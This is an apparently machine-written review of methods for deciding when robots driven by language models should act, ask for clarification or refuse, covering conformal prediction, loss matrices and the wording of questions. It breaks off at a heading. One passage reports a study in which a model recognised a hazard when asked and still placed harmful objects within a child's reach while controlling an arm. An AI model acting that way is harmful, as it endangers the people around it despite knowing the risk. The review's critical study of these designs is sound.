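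The researchers tested two small models on 40 instructions, half of them ambiguous. Google's Gemma 3 judged 82.5% correctly: it flagged 17 of the 20 ambiguous instructions and accepted 16 of the 20 clear ones. Meta's Llama 3.2 judged 70% correctly.

Gemma's three misses are compatible with the method's 10% allowance, because a detector with a true miss rate of 10% would miss three or more out of 20 about a third of the time. It is more worrying that Gemma missed two of the five instructions whose ambiguity could harm a patient, since these are the cases the detector is meant to catch. Five cases are far too few to estimate that miss rate reliably.

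Davila and colleagues suggest that the text of an instruction contains too little information about the state of the operation. Averaging the evaluators' scores may add to the problem. If the safety evaluator gives a 5 and the other four give 0, the average is only 1, although the penalty for disagreement partly offsets this.

The system may also have seen its test questions before, because the paper describes 40 calibration instructions and 40 test instructions without stating that they are different. If they are the same, the results are probably better than they would be on new instructions. The paper's breakdown by type of ambiguity adds up to 16 ambiguous instructions caught by Gemma and 12 caught by Llama, but its totals are 17 and 16. The study shows that the approach is feasible, but surgeons shouldn't rely on the 82.5% figure.

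### Kitchen tasks that defeat the method

AmbiK, the benchmark by Ivanova and colleagues, tests whether systems using such methods ask for clarification at the right moments. It contains 1,000 pairs of kitchen tasks that differ by only a few words. For example, in a kitchen with a ceramic mug and a glass mug, one task specifies coffee in "a ceramic mug" and the other just "a mug". The system should ask which mug to use only in the second task.

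The team compared KnowNo with two other conformal methods. LAP multiplies the model's confidence in each option by an estimate of whether the action is possible and safe. LofreeCP doesn't need the model's probabilities, because it estimates confidence mainly from how often the model gives the same answer when asked repeatedly. The researchers calibrated each method on 100 tasks with an 80% target and tested it on 800. These are the results for two of the four models they used:

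| Share of tasks with a question | Clear tasks | Ambiguous tasks (preferences) |
|---|---|---|
| KnowNo, GPT-4 | 0% | 0% |
| KnowNo, Llama 3 | 52% | 50% |
| LAP, GPT-4 | 0% | 0% |
| LAP, Llama 3 | 8% | 8% |
| LofreeCP, GPT-4 | 22% | 18% |
| LofreeCP, Llama 3 | 75% | 77% |

For every combination of method and model, the rate of asking questions was at most two percentage points higher on ambiguous tasks than on clear ones. Ivanova and colleagues blame the lack of questions on overconfidence, since the models, especially GPT, gave nearly all the probability to one option.

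Conformal prediction should still work when a model is overconfident, because calibration is supposed to loosen the threshold until the set usually contains the right answer. But no threshold can keep an option that the model never proposed. KnowNo's sets for preference tasks contained only 2% to 32% of the key words that the right action should include, which suggests that the right action was often missing. The kitchens in AmbiK hold about 23 objects on average, whereas KnowNo's original scenes had three or four. On KnowNo's own tasks, the AmbiK team got a success rate of 79%, close to the original result.

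Some of the paper's figures conflict. The text says that only LofreeCP kept more options for the ambiguous task than for its clear partner in at least 10% of pairs, but a table shows that KnowNo did so in 16% to 40% of pairs with most models. Another table indicates that KnowNo never kept more than one option with GPT-3.5. If so, the 27% listed for KnowNo with that model can't be right.

The scoring is also a poor fit for dangerous work. In AmbiK's safety tasks, such as choosing a microwave-safe plate, a robot gets full marks for not asking, because it is expected to know the answer. An empty set of candidate actions also counts as not asking. GPT-4 with KnowNo therefore gets a perfect score on safety tasks by never asking.

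### Fewer needless questions

Later researchers have mostly tried to improve the model's confidence before calibration. Liang and colleagues gave the model a library of 400 solved tasks, each with an explanation of why certain options were valid. For a new instruction, the system looks up the three most similar tasks and has the model reason about the options before it scores them. They tested this "introspective planning" both with conformal prediction and in a direct version, where the model simply lists the options it considers valid:

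| 200 household tasks, GPT-4 Turbo | KnowNo | Introspective, conformal | Introspective, direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right option kept | 84.5% | 87.5% | 96.5% |
| Asked about a clear task | 51.3% | 6.4% | 0.0% |
| Wrong when acting without asking | 35.3% | 21.6% | 3.8% |
| Set out to do something unsafe | 1.0% | 1.5% | 0.5% |

The reasoning removed most of the needless questions. It didn't make the conformal version safer, although the difference in the last row is only between two tasks and three. The version with no statistical guarantee had the best results.

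One reason is that this form of conformal prediction assumes that only one option is right. When two tanks fit the instruction equally well, even an excellent model has to split its probability between them. A threshold loose enough to keep both may also keep options that make no sense. Liang and colleagues tried calibrating on whole sets of valid options, but the robot became too cautious.

With the direct version, designers can't set the error rate in advance and have to measure it. They could also run both versions and have the drone ask whenever either finds a second reading.

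Sources disagree about whether introspective planning can tell an ambiguous instruction from a difficult one. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, credits Liang and colleagues with separating the two. But Liang and colleagues warn that their method can't distinguish between types of uncertainty, so it may not be safe enough for safety-critical systems. The remedy depends on the type of uncertainty, since a supervisor can say which tank they meant but can't make the drone's planner more competent.

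Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025), in *CoFineLLM*, instead trained the model to produce smaller sets. Ordinary training rewards the model for giving the right action a high probability. CoFineLLM adds a penalty for each training example:

$$\text{penalty} = \begin{cases} \max(0,\; p_{\text{rival}} - \delta) & \text{if } p_{\text{right}} \geq \delta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $\delta$ is the lowest probability at which an option stays in the set, and $p_{\text{rival}}$ is the probability of the most likely wrong action. The penalty applies only if the right action is in the set, so the model first learns to include the right action and then to exclude wrong ones. The software recalculates $\delta$ regularly as the model changes.

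With a 95% target, this reduced requests for help from 12.7% to 9.7% of steps, and the share of missions completed without any help rose from 41.2% to 49.8%. At a 96% target, requests fell only from 14.4% to 13.3%. On 80 missions with different objects and a different layout, the system still succeeded 98.1% of the time without recalibration.

The test used a very small model in a simple grid world, with clear instructions such as "pick up the yellow ball". The model asked for help because it was unsure how to carry out the task, never because the instruction had two readings. On ambiguous instructions, the same training could teach the model not to ask when it should. If the training data marks the fuel tank as the only right answer to "the tank by the gate", the penalty teaches the model to rule out the water tank, so it no longer has a reason to ask which tank is meant.

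Other teams use the prediction set for different decisions. In *CovNav* (2026), a navigating robot uses conformal prediction to decide when to switch from quick answers to slower reasoning, which could spare a busy operator some questions. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) calibrates a vision-language model that compares descriptions of the outcomes of the robot's possible movements, with "none" as an extra option.

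The approach is harder to apply to robot models that turn an instruction directly into movements, because they have no short list of options to score. *INSIGHT* (Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald, 2025) compared a conformal threshold on such a model's uncertainty with a small monitor trained to track how the uncertainty changes. In runs that ended in failure, the conformal threshold triggered a call for help on 12% of steps and the monitor on 47%. In successful runs, the figures were 3% and 5%. To train this monitor, an expert had to label every step of the training runs. When trained only on whether each run had succeeded, the monitor triggered a call for help on about 10% of steps in failing runs, slightly less often than the conformal threshold.

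## When should a machine act, ask or refuse?

Suppose a drone acts whenever it is at least 90% sure that it has understood an instruction. That threshold is sensible if a misunderstanding would mean photographing the wrong side of the water tank, but reckless if it would mean hovering three metres from the fuel tank. A needless question takes the supervisor a few seconds in either case, so the drone should need more confidence before it flies near the fuel tank. A single threshold can't account for this difference, and neither can a conformal guarantee, which treats all errors alike.

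In the standard approach from decision theory, the designer scores how bad each mistake would be, and the machine multiplies each score by the mistake's probability and picks the action with the lowest expected total. *Act or Clarify?* (2026), a study of communication, uses this approach to predict that uncertainty matters most when mistakes are serious.

### A price for every mistake

Derner applies the idea to robots in CATWAY, a program that decides whether a robot should carry out an instruction before the robot does anything. It uses a loss matrix, a table giving the cost of each action under each possible condition of the instruction:

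| | Clear | Ambiguous | Infeasible | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The units are arbitrary, and only the ratios affect the decision. Acting on an unsafe instruction is as bad as asking 20 needless questions, and refusing a clear instruction is as bad as asking four.

The thresholds follow from the table. Suppose an instruction is clear with probability $p$ and otherwise ambiguous. Acting has an expected cost of $5(1-p)$ and asking has an expected cost of $p$, so acting is better when

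$$5(1-p) < p \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p > \tfrac{5}{6} \approx 83.3\%$$

If the alternative is that the instruction is unsafe, acting costs $20(1-p)$ and asking costs $p + 2(1-p)$:

$$20(1-p) < p + 2(1-p) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p > \tfrac{18}{19} \approx 94.7\%$$

Three cases show the effect:

| Estimate | Act | Ask | Refuse | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% clear, 20% ambiguous | 1.00 | 0.80 | 3.80 | Ask |
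| 90% clear, 10% ambiguous | 0.50 | 0.90 | 3.90 | Act |
| 94% clear, 6% unsafe | 1.20 | 1.06 | 3.76 | Ask |

The robot acts at 90% and asks at 94%, which no single threshold could reproduce.

When all four conditions are possible, the robot acts only if

$$p_{\text{clear}} > 5\,p_{\text{ambiguous}} + 2\,p_{\text{infeasible}} + 18\,p_{\text{unsafe}}$$

When the robot does not act, it refuses if $4\,p_{\text{infeasible}} + 5\,p_{\text{unsafe}} > 3$ and otherwise asks. If the only doubt is whether the instruction is clear or unsafe, the robot asks when the chance of danger is between about 5% and 60%. If the only doubt is whether the instruction is clear or ambiguous, the robot never refuses, because asking carries a lower penalty than refusing in both cases.

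A penalty of 20 is far too low if "unsafe" means that someone could die. Few people would accept a death to save a supervisor from 21 needless questions. With a penalty of 1,000, the robot would need to be 99.9% sure before acting, and it would ask about nearly everything unless its probabilities were extremely accurate.

### The decision after the reply

If CATWAY asks, it adds the person's reply to the instruction and estimates the four probabilities again. It then has to act or refuse, because the design allows only one question.

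A robot that can no longer ask needs less certainty to act. If the instruction is either clear or unsafe, acting only has to be better than refusing, so the condition becomes $20(1-p) < 4p$ and the threshold falls from 94.7% to 83.3%. Suppose the supervisor replies "Yes, exactly as I said" about the instruction that was 94% likely to be clear and 6% likely to be unsafe. If the estimate doesn't change, the robot goes ahead even though it has learned nothing new about the danger.

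The threshold for ambiguity falls even further, from five-sixths to one-third. Suppose the drone asks which tank to inspect and the supervisor answers, "The one by the gate." If the drone now estimates a 60% chance that the instruction is ambiguous, acting has an expected loss of 3.0 and refusing has one of 3.4, so the drone flies to a tank even though the instruction is probably still ambiguous and a second question would be much better.

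Derner tested CATWAY with scripted replies to its questions. The replies clarified every ambiguous instruction and confirmed all the others with "Yes, exactly as I said. Go ahead." CATWAY never carried out an unsafe instruction after this confirmation, but it had asked about an unsafe instruction only three times in 852 decisions and refused the rest immediately, so the test shows very little about how it responds to someone who insists.

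### How eleven answers become a probability

The loss matrix is only as good as the probabilities that go into it. CATWAY gives a language model the scene, the safety rules and the instruction, and asks it ten times which of the four conditions applies. The answers can differ because the model picks its words partly at random. A simple way to turn the tally into a probability is

$$p_c = \frac{n_c + \nu}{10 + 4\nu}$$

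Here $n_c$ is the number of answers that name condition $c$, and $\nu$ is a small number that gives some probability to conditions that no answer names. The designer chooses the $\nu$ that best fits a set of labelled examples.

This works badly when the model gives the same answer every time, as it did on 74% to 98% of the calibration instructions, depending on the model. Suppose all ten answers are "clear". With $\nu = 0.5$, the probability of "clear" is 87.5% and that of each other condition is about 4.2%. The robot asks because 87.5% is less than 25 times 4.2%, or about 104%. With $\nu = 0.25$, the figures to compare are 93% and 57%, so the robot acts. The threshold between acting and asking is $\nu = 5/12$, and because $\nu$ is fitted in advance, the robot does the same thing for every instruction that gets ten "clear" answers.

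For two of the six model set-ups that Derner tested, the fitted number was above 5/12. With those set-ups, a robot relying on the ten answers alone would have asked about every clear instruction in all the tests.

Agreement among a model's repeated answers is also weak evidence that they are right. Google's Gemma 4, used without a reasoning step, called 199 household instructions clear all ten times, but 38 of them were unclear. In two other settings, it called 42 instructions clear all ten times, and all 42 were. Asking for clarification despite this agreement was therefore reasonable in the home but wasted time in the other two settings.

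CATWAY adds an eleventh call, in which the model rates the instruction's ambiguity, infeasibility and risk from 0 to 1. A logistic regression combines these scores with the ten answers, using weights learned from labelled examples. Ten "clear" answers can then produce a lower probability when the risk score is high than when it is low. Derner fitted the regression on 432 household instructions and used it unchanged in every later test.

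### What CATWAY saved

The tests used three small models, Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemma 4, each with and without a short reasoning step. The models received 441 new household instructions and 181 split between a robot arm in a factory cell and an indoor delivery robot. Another 198 came from TRUST-NAV, a set of smart-home navigation instructions that Sobczak, Keleşoğlu and Nowak (2026) introduced in *Risk-Aware Semantic Grounding for Trustworthy LLM-Based Robot Planning*.

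Derner compared CATWAY with three simpler ways of using the same models. The first prompts the model to choose whether to act, ask or refuse. The second also states the costs in the prompt. In the third, the model writes a plan, and the plan's first step counts as the decision.

| Mean loss per instruction | Household | New settings | TRUST-NAV |
|---|---|---|---|
| CATWAY, eleven calls | 0.277 | 0.052 | 0.120 |
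| CATWAY-Lite, two calls | 0.325 | 0.073 | 0.126 |
| Conformal rule on ten answers | 0.399 | 0.053 | 0.105 |
| Model told the costs | 0.573 | 0.173 | 0.187 |
| Model writes a plan | 0.816 | 0.364 | 0.292 |
| Model asked directly | 0.827 | 0.308 | 0.402 |

On household instructions, CATWAY's mean loss was 0.28, against 0.57 to 0.83 for the simpler methods, and its loss was significantly lower in all 18 comparisons (six model set-ups by three methods). In the new settings, its loss was significantly lower in 9 of 18 comparisons. It was also lower in eight of the other nine, but not significantly, and the test was too small to detect modest differences. On TRUST-NAV, CATWAY's loss was significantly lower in 10 of 18. The conformal rule did about as well as CATWAY outside the home, so most of CATWAY's advantage over that rule is on instructions like those it learned from.

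CATWAY carried out none of the 142 unsafe instructions with any model, though its true failure rate could still be about 2%. The conformal rule also carried out none, and the directly questioned models carried out only one in 852 decisions. Because the models rarely acted unsafely even without CATWAY, the test is weak evidence that the method prevents disasters. CATWAY's lower loss came almost entirely from handling less dangerous mistakes better.

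The price was more interruptions. CATWAY acted at once on 72% of the clear household instructions, compared with 92% for the directly questioned models.

Eleven calls cost about a fifth of a US cent at the study's average price, which hardly matters, but the delay from waiting for eleven answers might. The language models only judged written descriptions, and no robot acted on their judgments. The author also chose the costs himself, although CATWAY usually kept its lead when he varied them. He had already seen test results when he defined the family of 120 designs and the rule for selecting CATWAY from it, so the figures may be slightly too favourable. An AI model from the same family as one of the tested models drafted all the instructions for the new settings.

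### Scores, fixed rules and weighted risks

Earlier systems also choose between acting, asking and refusing, but their designers set the thresholds by hand. CLARA, by Park and colleagues, prompts a language model for an action 15 times, changing the examples in the prompt and the order of the objects each time. It then measures how far apart the proposed objects are in meaning by representing words as lists of numbers. If the average distance is below a threshold, the robot acts. Otherwise, CLARA prompts the model for a yes or no on whether the robot can do the task. The robot asks a question if the answer is yes and declines if it is no.

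CLARA sets its uncertainty threshold at the value that 80% of known clear commands fall below, so about one clear command in five will be classed as uncertain. In tests with models from 2023, CLARA with its best model sorted 71% of commands correctly into clear, ambiguous and infeasible, compared with 53% for the best alternative. One failure was "Cook something delicious for me", which scored 1.22, below the threshold of 1.24, so the robot reached for the bacon without asking.

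A more serious problem is that distance in meaning doesn't measure danger. "Water tank" and "fuel tank" are similar phrases, so a model that alternated between them could get a low uncertainty score. CLARA also has no category for unsafe instructions.

SafeGate puts safety first. Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, have a language model list the hazards of a command, with their severity, whether the robot can prevent them, and what information is missing. Fixed rules then apply in order:

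1. Refuse if there is a severe hazard that the robot can't prevent.
2. Ask if it is unknown whether the robot can prevent a severe hazard.
3. Stop if a hazard matches nothing in a library of known hazards, until someone adds it.
4. Ask if critical information is missing, or if the model is unsure whether a critical hazard exists.
5. Otherwise, go ahead.

Engineers can trace each of SafeGate's decisions to a rule, which helps after an accident. In a test with 230 tasks, SafeGate authorised 92.8% of the safe ones and none of the unsafe ones, but it asked about only 28.3% of the ambiguous ones. When GPT-4o, the model inside SafeGate, made the decisions alone, it also authorised no unsafe tasks and asked about 91.3% of the ambiguous ones. However, it asked unnecessarily about 48.2% of the safe ones.

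Obi and colleagues consider GPT-4o impractical because of those needless questions, but the loss matrix ranks it above SafeGate. With Derner's loss values, GPT-4o alone loses about 0.32 to 0.36 per task and SafeGate 0.52 to 0.81, depending on whether the systems acted or refused when they didn't ask about an ambiguous task. SafeGate does better only if the penalty for a needless question is at least twice what Derner assumes. That weighting might well be acceptable in a household, but probably not in an operating theatre.

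Sobczak and colleagues use a weighted sum. A language model scores an instruction from 0 to 1 for ambiguity ($s_a$), for mentioning things that don't exist ($s_h$) and for contradicting the map ($s_c$), as in "the refrigerator in the bedroom":

$$R = 0.30\,s_a + 0.40\,s_h + 0.30\,s_c$$

The robot acts if $R$ is at most 0.30, asks if it is above 0.30 but at most 0.70, and refuses if it is higher. Because $R$ is a sum, it can stay low even when one problem is severe. A completely ambiguous instruction with no other fault has $s_a = 1$ and $R = 0.30$, so the robot would act on it. The designers therefore added separate limits that override the sum. For instance, the robot asks if the ambiguity score is above 0.40, unless the instruction has already failed one of the other two limits.

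With these limits, the system asked for clarification on 87.8% of the ambiguous instructions in its own benchmark, against 78.0% for the same language model planning from a simple list of objects. But it also did not act on many good instructions with several steps, and it made slightly fewer correct decisions overall (84.0% against 85.0%). When Derner applied the weighted rule in his new settings, it lost 0.171 per instruction, compared with 0.052 for CATWAY. It has no score for physical danger.

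All these designs separate the decision to act, ask or refuse from the control of the robot's movements. *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting* (2026) gives a reason to keep them separate. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra controlled a robot arm and received instructions that would put something harmful within reach of a child or a pet. Its control prompt included an instruction to work toward the user's goal. In a separate check before any movement, the model saw the same scene and had to answer yes or no. As the title indicates, the model could recognise a hazard when asked about it and still carry out the instruction when controlling the arm.

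### What a question is worth

A robot should ask a question only if the answer could change what it does. If both tanks need inspecting today and the order doesn't matter, it has no need to ask which one the supervisor meant. *Value of Information* (2026) turns this into a rule. The robot estimates how much better its best action would be after each possible answer, averages over the answers, and asks only if the gain outweighs the burden of asking. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, used such a rule for household planning. It satisfied people's preferences 13% to 15% better than a model trained to ask clarifying questions, while asking a fifth as many questions.

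People also give vague and wrong answers, which makes asking less useful. Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, calculate the effect for a robot that has dropped an object or failed to find one. They assign a penalty of 1 for the right repair, a further 10 for a wrong repair, and 3 for a question. The person's answer is right 80% of the time, useless 15% and wrong 5%. With these figures, the robot should ask if its diagnosis is less than 59% likely to be right. If the penalty for a question is 1, the threshold rises to 82%, and if it is 10, the robot should never ask.

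Six small open models did not adjust to these penalties. Some asked every time, even when the penalty for asking was 10, while another rarely asked even when the penalty was low. Derner found that newer models, particularly those with a reasoning step, did better when the prompt stated the penalties. Applying the penalties in ordinary code is still safer because an engineer can check the arithmetic.

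The robot may also be able to get the answer more easily from its own sensors than from the person. In Pathak and Krishna's simulation, a classifier trained on the robot's force sensors was 99% accurate at identifying why an object had slipped, compared with at most 55% for classifiers trained on camera images. Reading the sensors carried a penalty of 0.5 and was the best choice for four of the six models when the penalty for asking a question was 6 or more. Similarly, a drone could fly round the lorry to check whether a tank is behind it before asking.

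### Who should set the costs

Derner calls his numbers a preference rather than an estimate and leaves the choice to the operator. That works for a home robot, where the same person answers the questions and suffers most of the consequences. At an industrial site, the supervisor has to answer every question, but everyone nearby shares the risk of a fire. A supervisor who has been asked forty questions in one morning has a strong incentive to choose numbers that make the machine ask less often.

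The people responsible for site safety should therefore set the penalty for dangerous actions, and the supervisor should be able to adjust the penalty for questions only within limits. One way to set these penalties is to ask people how many needless questions they would accept to prevent one particular accident. Their answers will vary, so the designers should check whether the differences change what the drone does, and they need to resolve them only if they do.

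One table for the whole site is also too coarse. CATWAY gives the same penalty of 5 for acting on any ambiguous instruction, whether the robot might fetch the wrong mug or fly to the wrong tank. The penalty should be higher when one of the readings is dangerous. With a penalty of 20, the robot would need to be about 95% sure before acting on a possibly ambiguous instruction, so it would ask in the 90% case from the earlier table. The designers could keep separate tables for different actions, with higher penalties for flying near fuel than for turning a camera.

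### When waiting is dangerous

A fixed penalty for questions assumes that the situation won't get worse while the robot waits. If a surgeon asks a robot to clamp a bleeding vessel and the robot asks a question, the patient loses blood during the delay. Designers can add the expected harm from the delay to the penalty for asking. When an instruction is 80% clear and 20% ambiguous, asking is better than acting by only 0.2 before that harm is added, so even a slight harm from waiting makes it better to act. When the instruction is 50% clear and 50% ambiguous, asking is better by 2.0, and is still worthwhile with a moderate delay.

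Even when asking causes a harmful delay, acting isn't always the better choice. If the instruction is equally likely to be clear or unsafe, the expected loss is 10 for acting, 1.5 for asking and 2 for refusing, so refusing becomes the best choice if the delay adds more than 0.5 to the loss from asking. But refusing can cause harm too, because the vessel is still bleeding. An emergency therefore needs a new table with higher losses for both asking and refusing, and the team has to write it in advance.

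The burden of a question also depends on when the machine asks it. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) sets the penalty for interrupting highest just after a question, then lowers it steadily to a minimum. This prevents a burst of minor questions, but the machine should be able to override the penalty when an ambiguity is dangerous.

Asking earlier is often the best way to reduce the harm from delay. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) varied when AI agents received missing information during long tasks. Information about the goal helped only in roughly the first 10% of the work, while supplying missing inputs helped until about halfway. In 300 sessions where the agents chose when to ask, they asked about goals far too late. A surgical team, for example, could agree on what "the usual clamp" means before the first incision.

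### Can the machine simply hold still?

A drone can often hover while it waits for an answer, which makes asking a question much more practical. *Fly0* (2026) describes a drone that hovers if its last reliable fix on the target is more than four seconds old and no new one is available. If it loses contact for ten seconds with the software that interprets its surroundings, it returns home or lands. These rules deal with stale information and lost service, but a drone could use the same sequence while it waits for an answer.

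Holding still gives the drone time to ask which tank is meant, but it still has to ask, because hovering won't tell it the answer. The hold also has to be safe. Christensen, Tufte and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation models on the bridge*, point out that Ren and colleagues' KnowNo relies on a robot being able to freeze and wait for a person. A ship can't freeze, since it has to work against wind and current to keep its position. Until an operator takes over, their system for small vessels either holds position or picks one cautious manoeuvre from a set of routes that stay in open water. They cite experiments on inland vessels in which taking control took more than 20 seconds even in simple situations.

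Stopping when uncertain can cause problems, as self-driving cars show. In *When Stopping Fails*, Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026) collected public reports of cars that did this and blocked traffic or got in the way of emergency crews. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) warns that stopping doesn't necessarily reduce risk to an acceptable level. A stop that was safe at first can also become dangerous as traffic changes. *Automated vehicles* (2026) notes that a remote operator may then find that moving the car and leaving it where it is both carry an unacceptable risk.

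Holding should therefore have its own row in the loss matrix, with losses that depend on the place and rise with time. Hovering 30 metres from both tanks does little harm until the battery runs low, but hovering three metres from the fuel tank breaks the site's rule immediately. Both tanks are by the gate, so the drone can fly to a point at a safe distance from each while it waits for the supervisor's answer.

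## What makes a clarifying question work for the person asked?

A drone that hovers at a safe distance from both tanks still has to ask a question the supervisor can answer correctly. A poor question can leave the instruction ambiguous or lead the supervisor to approve the wrong tank.

### Four ways to ask about two tanks

| Question | Reply it needs | What a good reply settles | Mistake it invites |
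|---|---|---|---|
| "Please repeat." | The whole instruction | Which words the supervisor said | Repeating "the tank by the gate" |
| "The fuel tank?" | Yes or no | Whether it is that tank | Saying yes out of habit |
| "The water tank or the fuel tank?" | A name | Which of the two it is | Picking from the list when neither is right |
| "Which tank do you mean?" | A description | Possibly a tank the drone hasn't seen | A reply that is ambiguous too |

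"Please repeat" helps when noise has garbled a supervisor's instruction to a drone. If the drone heard every word, repetition adds nothing, and the supervisor may blame the radio and just speak louder.

If there are only two tanks and the drone knows about both, a yes-or-no question or a list can identify the right one in one reply. But if a lorry hides a third tank from the drone and the supervisor answers "no" to "The fuel tank?", the drone will go to the water tank by elimination, even though the supervisor never mentioned that tank. An open question gives the supervisor a chance to name the third tank.

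With more candidates, yes-or-no questions work best when each one splits the remaining group in half. Finding one object among $n$ then takes about $\log_2 n$ questions, so three are enough for eight tanks, while asking about the tanks one at a time could take seven.

*ProCompNav* (Kwon, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach for a robot that searches a building for, say, "the cabinet". The robot first lists several cabinets it has found, then looks for a feature that only some of them have, such as a television on top. It asks whether the right cabinet has that feature and discards the ones that don't fit the answer. In simulation, it needed an average of 2.2 questions, compared with 4.1 for a version that asked open questions about each candidate. It also found the right object more often, in 23.7% of searches compared with 17.5%. Both rates are low, and in most of the failed searches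 the right object never got onto the robot's list, so no question could have helped.

The team also had 20 volunteers answer yes-or-no and open questions online while looking at a picture of the target. The median reply took 2.69 seconds for yes-or-no questions and 9.25 seconds for open ones, and all 20 preferred yes-or-no. But they answered yes-or-no questions by pressing a button and had to type their answers to open ones, and they were asked 27 open questions and only 13 yes-or-no ones. Half of the typed answers were a single word, so the gap would probably be smaller in speech.

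*Choose, Don't Label* (2026) measured how quickly and accurately people answer questions from software that tries to work out which program they want. People in its user study answered multiple-choice questions 38% more accurately than questions about a program's inputs and outputs, and took about as long. Choosing between programs is a different task from choosing between fuel tanks, where accuracy matters more than speed, but the result is some evidence for offering a short list of options.

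### What people want a robot to ask

*Miscommunication Recovery in Physically Situated Dialogue* (Marge and Rudnicky, 2015) suggested that people like a robot to list the options. In *Dempster-Shafer theoretic resolution of referential ambiguity*, Williams, Yazdani and colleagues (2018) tested how long the list can get. They asked 30 Americans online to imagine telling a robot to pick up "the mug" from a table with two to six mugs of different colours. For each number of mugs, participants chose between a question that named every mug and "Which mug would you like?"

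| Mugs on the table | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred the list | 70% | 20% | 13% | 7% | 10% |

The participants also compared two ways of asking about a red and a green mug, and 80% preferred "Would you like" to "Do you mean". The researchers attributed this to "Would you like" showing that the robot has understood what the person wants. In another comparison, 93% preferred ordinary wording to a sentence that began "I have an intention to know if you want me to have a goal". Two people chose the awkward wording, so a few of the other answers may also have been careless.

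In a second experiment, 92 people looked at photographs of a table with two, three or four bottles, markers or mugs, and wrote the question they would ask after hearing, for example, "I need the bottle!" The researchers collected the most common wordings and added their own system's question. Another 182 people then each picked the best question for one photograph.

With two candidates, "Do you need the green bottle or the silver bottle?" was by far the most popular question, at 45%. The system's version, which repeated "do you need" before the second bottle, got only 9%, and the researchers later changed the system to drop the repetition. With three candidates, the system's question, "Which one do you need?", got 24%, while the most popular question, which asked about colour, got 34%. With four candidates, the same system question got 20%, and the most popular question, again about colour,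 got 24%.

Williams and colleagues think this confirms the first experiment, but the support is weak. With two candidates, the two list questions together got only 55% of the votes, and the two colour questions got 45%. The instructions had also named each object by its colour, which may explain why so many people wrote questions about colour.

Both experiments measured what people liked, but not whether they answered correctly. A supervisor might find a list of three tanks tedious and still make fewer mistakes with it than with "Which tank?" On a dangerous site, that would be a good reason to use the list.

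### From candidates to a question

Williams and colleagues demonstrated their system in a simulated mountain rescue, where an operator tells a drone "Go to the pylon" and the map contains a red pylon and a blue one. The system first looks up every object it knows and estimates the probability $p_i$ that object $i$ fits the description. It then divides each probability by the total for all the likely candidates:

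$$m_i = \frac{p_i}{\sum_j p_j}$$

The map is certain that both objects are pylons, so each has a probability of 1 and a share of 0.5.

Next, the system works out what the operator wants. It applies a rule that a person who tells the drone to go somewhere wants it to be there, and the designers gave this rule a confidence of 0.7. Multiplying 0.5 by 0.7 gives 0.35 for each pylon. The system stores this as a range, using Dempster-Shafer theory, a way of reasoning that keeps doubt separate from missing knowledge. The range runs from 0.35, which is how far the evidence supports that pylon, to 0.65, which is how far the evidence leaves it possible. The system asks for clarification if the range is wide or if its midpoint is close to 0.5, and here the midpoint is exactly 0.5.

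The system's wording follows the result of the mug experiment. It names both candidates when there are two and asks a general question when there are more. To name an object, it adds properties until the description fits nothing else on the map. For example, "pylon" rules out the rocks and trees, and "red" rules out the blue pylon, so the drone asks about the red pylon and the blue pylon.

For the two tanks, this last step would prevent a useless question such as "Do you mean the tank by the gate?" But the system checks only that its description distinguishes the objects on its own map. If fog hides the colours, or the supervisor knows the tanks by number, a description that passes this check may still not tell the supervisor which tank the system means.

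The demonstration covers a single command and includes no measurements of how people responded. The system also asks as soon as it is its turn to speak, even if the operator is overloaded. If someone mentions a place that isn't on the map, the system assumes a new place exists and continues without asking.

### When "which one?" sounds like "yes"

The system also asks its question before considering whether any reading of the instruction is acceptable. Someone who asks "which one?" normally intends to act on your answer. A robot that asks which computer to knock over therefore seems willing to knock one over, even if it would refuse once it got an answer.

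*Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms* (Jackson and Williams, 2019) uses videos to test how a robot's clarifying question affects people's moral judgments. In one video, a man told a robot to knock over a computer in a laboratory, and the robot asked whether he meant the left or the right one. In the other, he told it to inspect a computer, and it asked the same question. Before and after the video, viewers rated how acceptable it would be for the robot to knock over a computer, and how acceptable the robot would think it. Asking which computer to knock over misled viewers about the robot's intentions and weakened their own objection to the act.

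*Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests* (Jackson and Williams, 2022) proposes that a robot check every reading of an instruction before asking about it. The robot simulates each possible action and discards any that it can't perform or that breaks a rule. If several readings remain, it asks only about those. If none remains, it explains why it can't do any of them. If exactly one remains, it says that it is assuming that reading and starts.

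Eighty people watched a video in which a man asks a robot to steal "the cash box" when there are two. Half saw the robot ask which box he meant, and half saw it say that it could steal neither because stealing is forbidden. People who saw the refusal thought the robot was more intelligent and its reply more appropriate. They were also less likely to think the robot considered theft acceptable, and found it less acceptable themselves for the robot to steal the box. The evidence for this last effect was the weakest but still strong. The results were about 19 times as likely if the refusal lowered the ratings as if it made no difference.

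The comparison is slightly biased toward the remedy, because one robot stated the rule aloud and the other video stopped before the robot could refuse. Some of the difference may come from hearing "forbidden" rather than from the absence of a question. Nobody gave the robot an order in these experiments, so they don't show whether an implied "yes" makes a supervisor more likely to insist on something dangerous.

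The checking step is still worth adopting for drones, but the rule for when only one reading remains is risky. The only tank permitted under the site's ten-metre rule isn't always the one the supervisor meant, and the supervisor can object to the announcement only if they are listening. Jackson and Williams suggest waiting for confirmation where a wrong assumption could have very serious consequences, which is clearly the case at a site with a fuel tank.

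### Busy people and habitual answers

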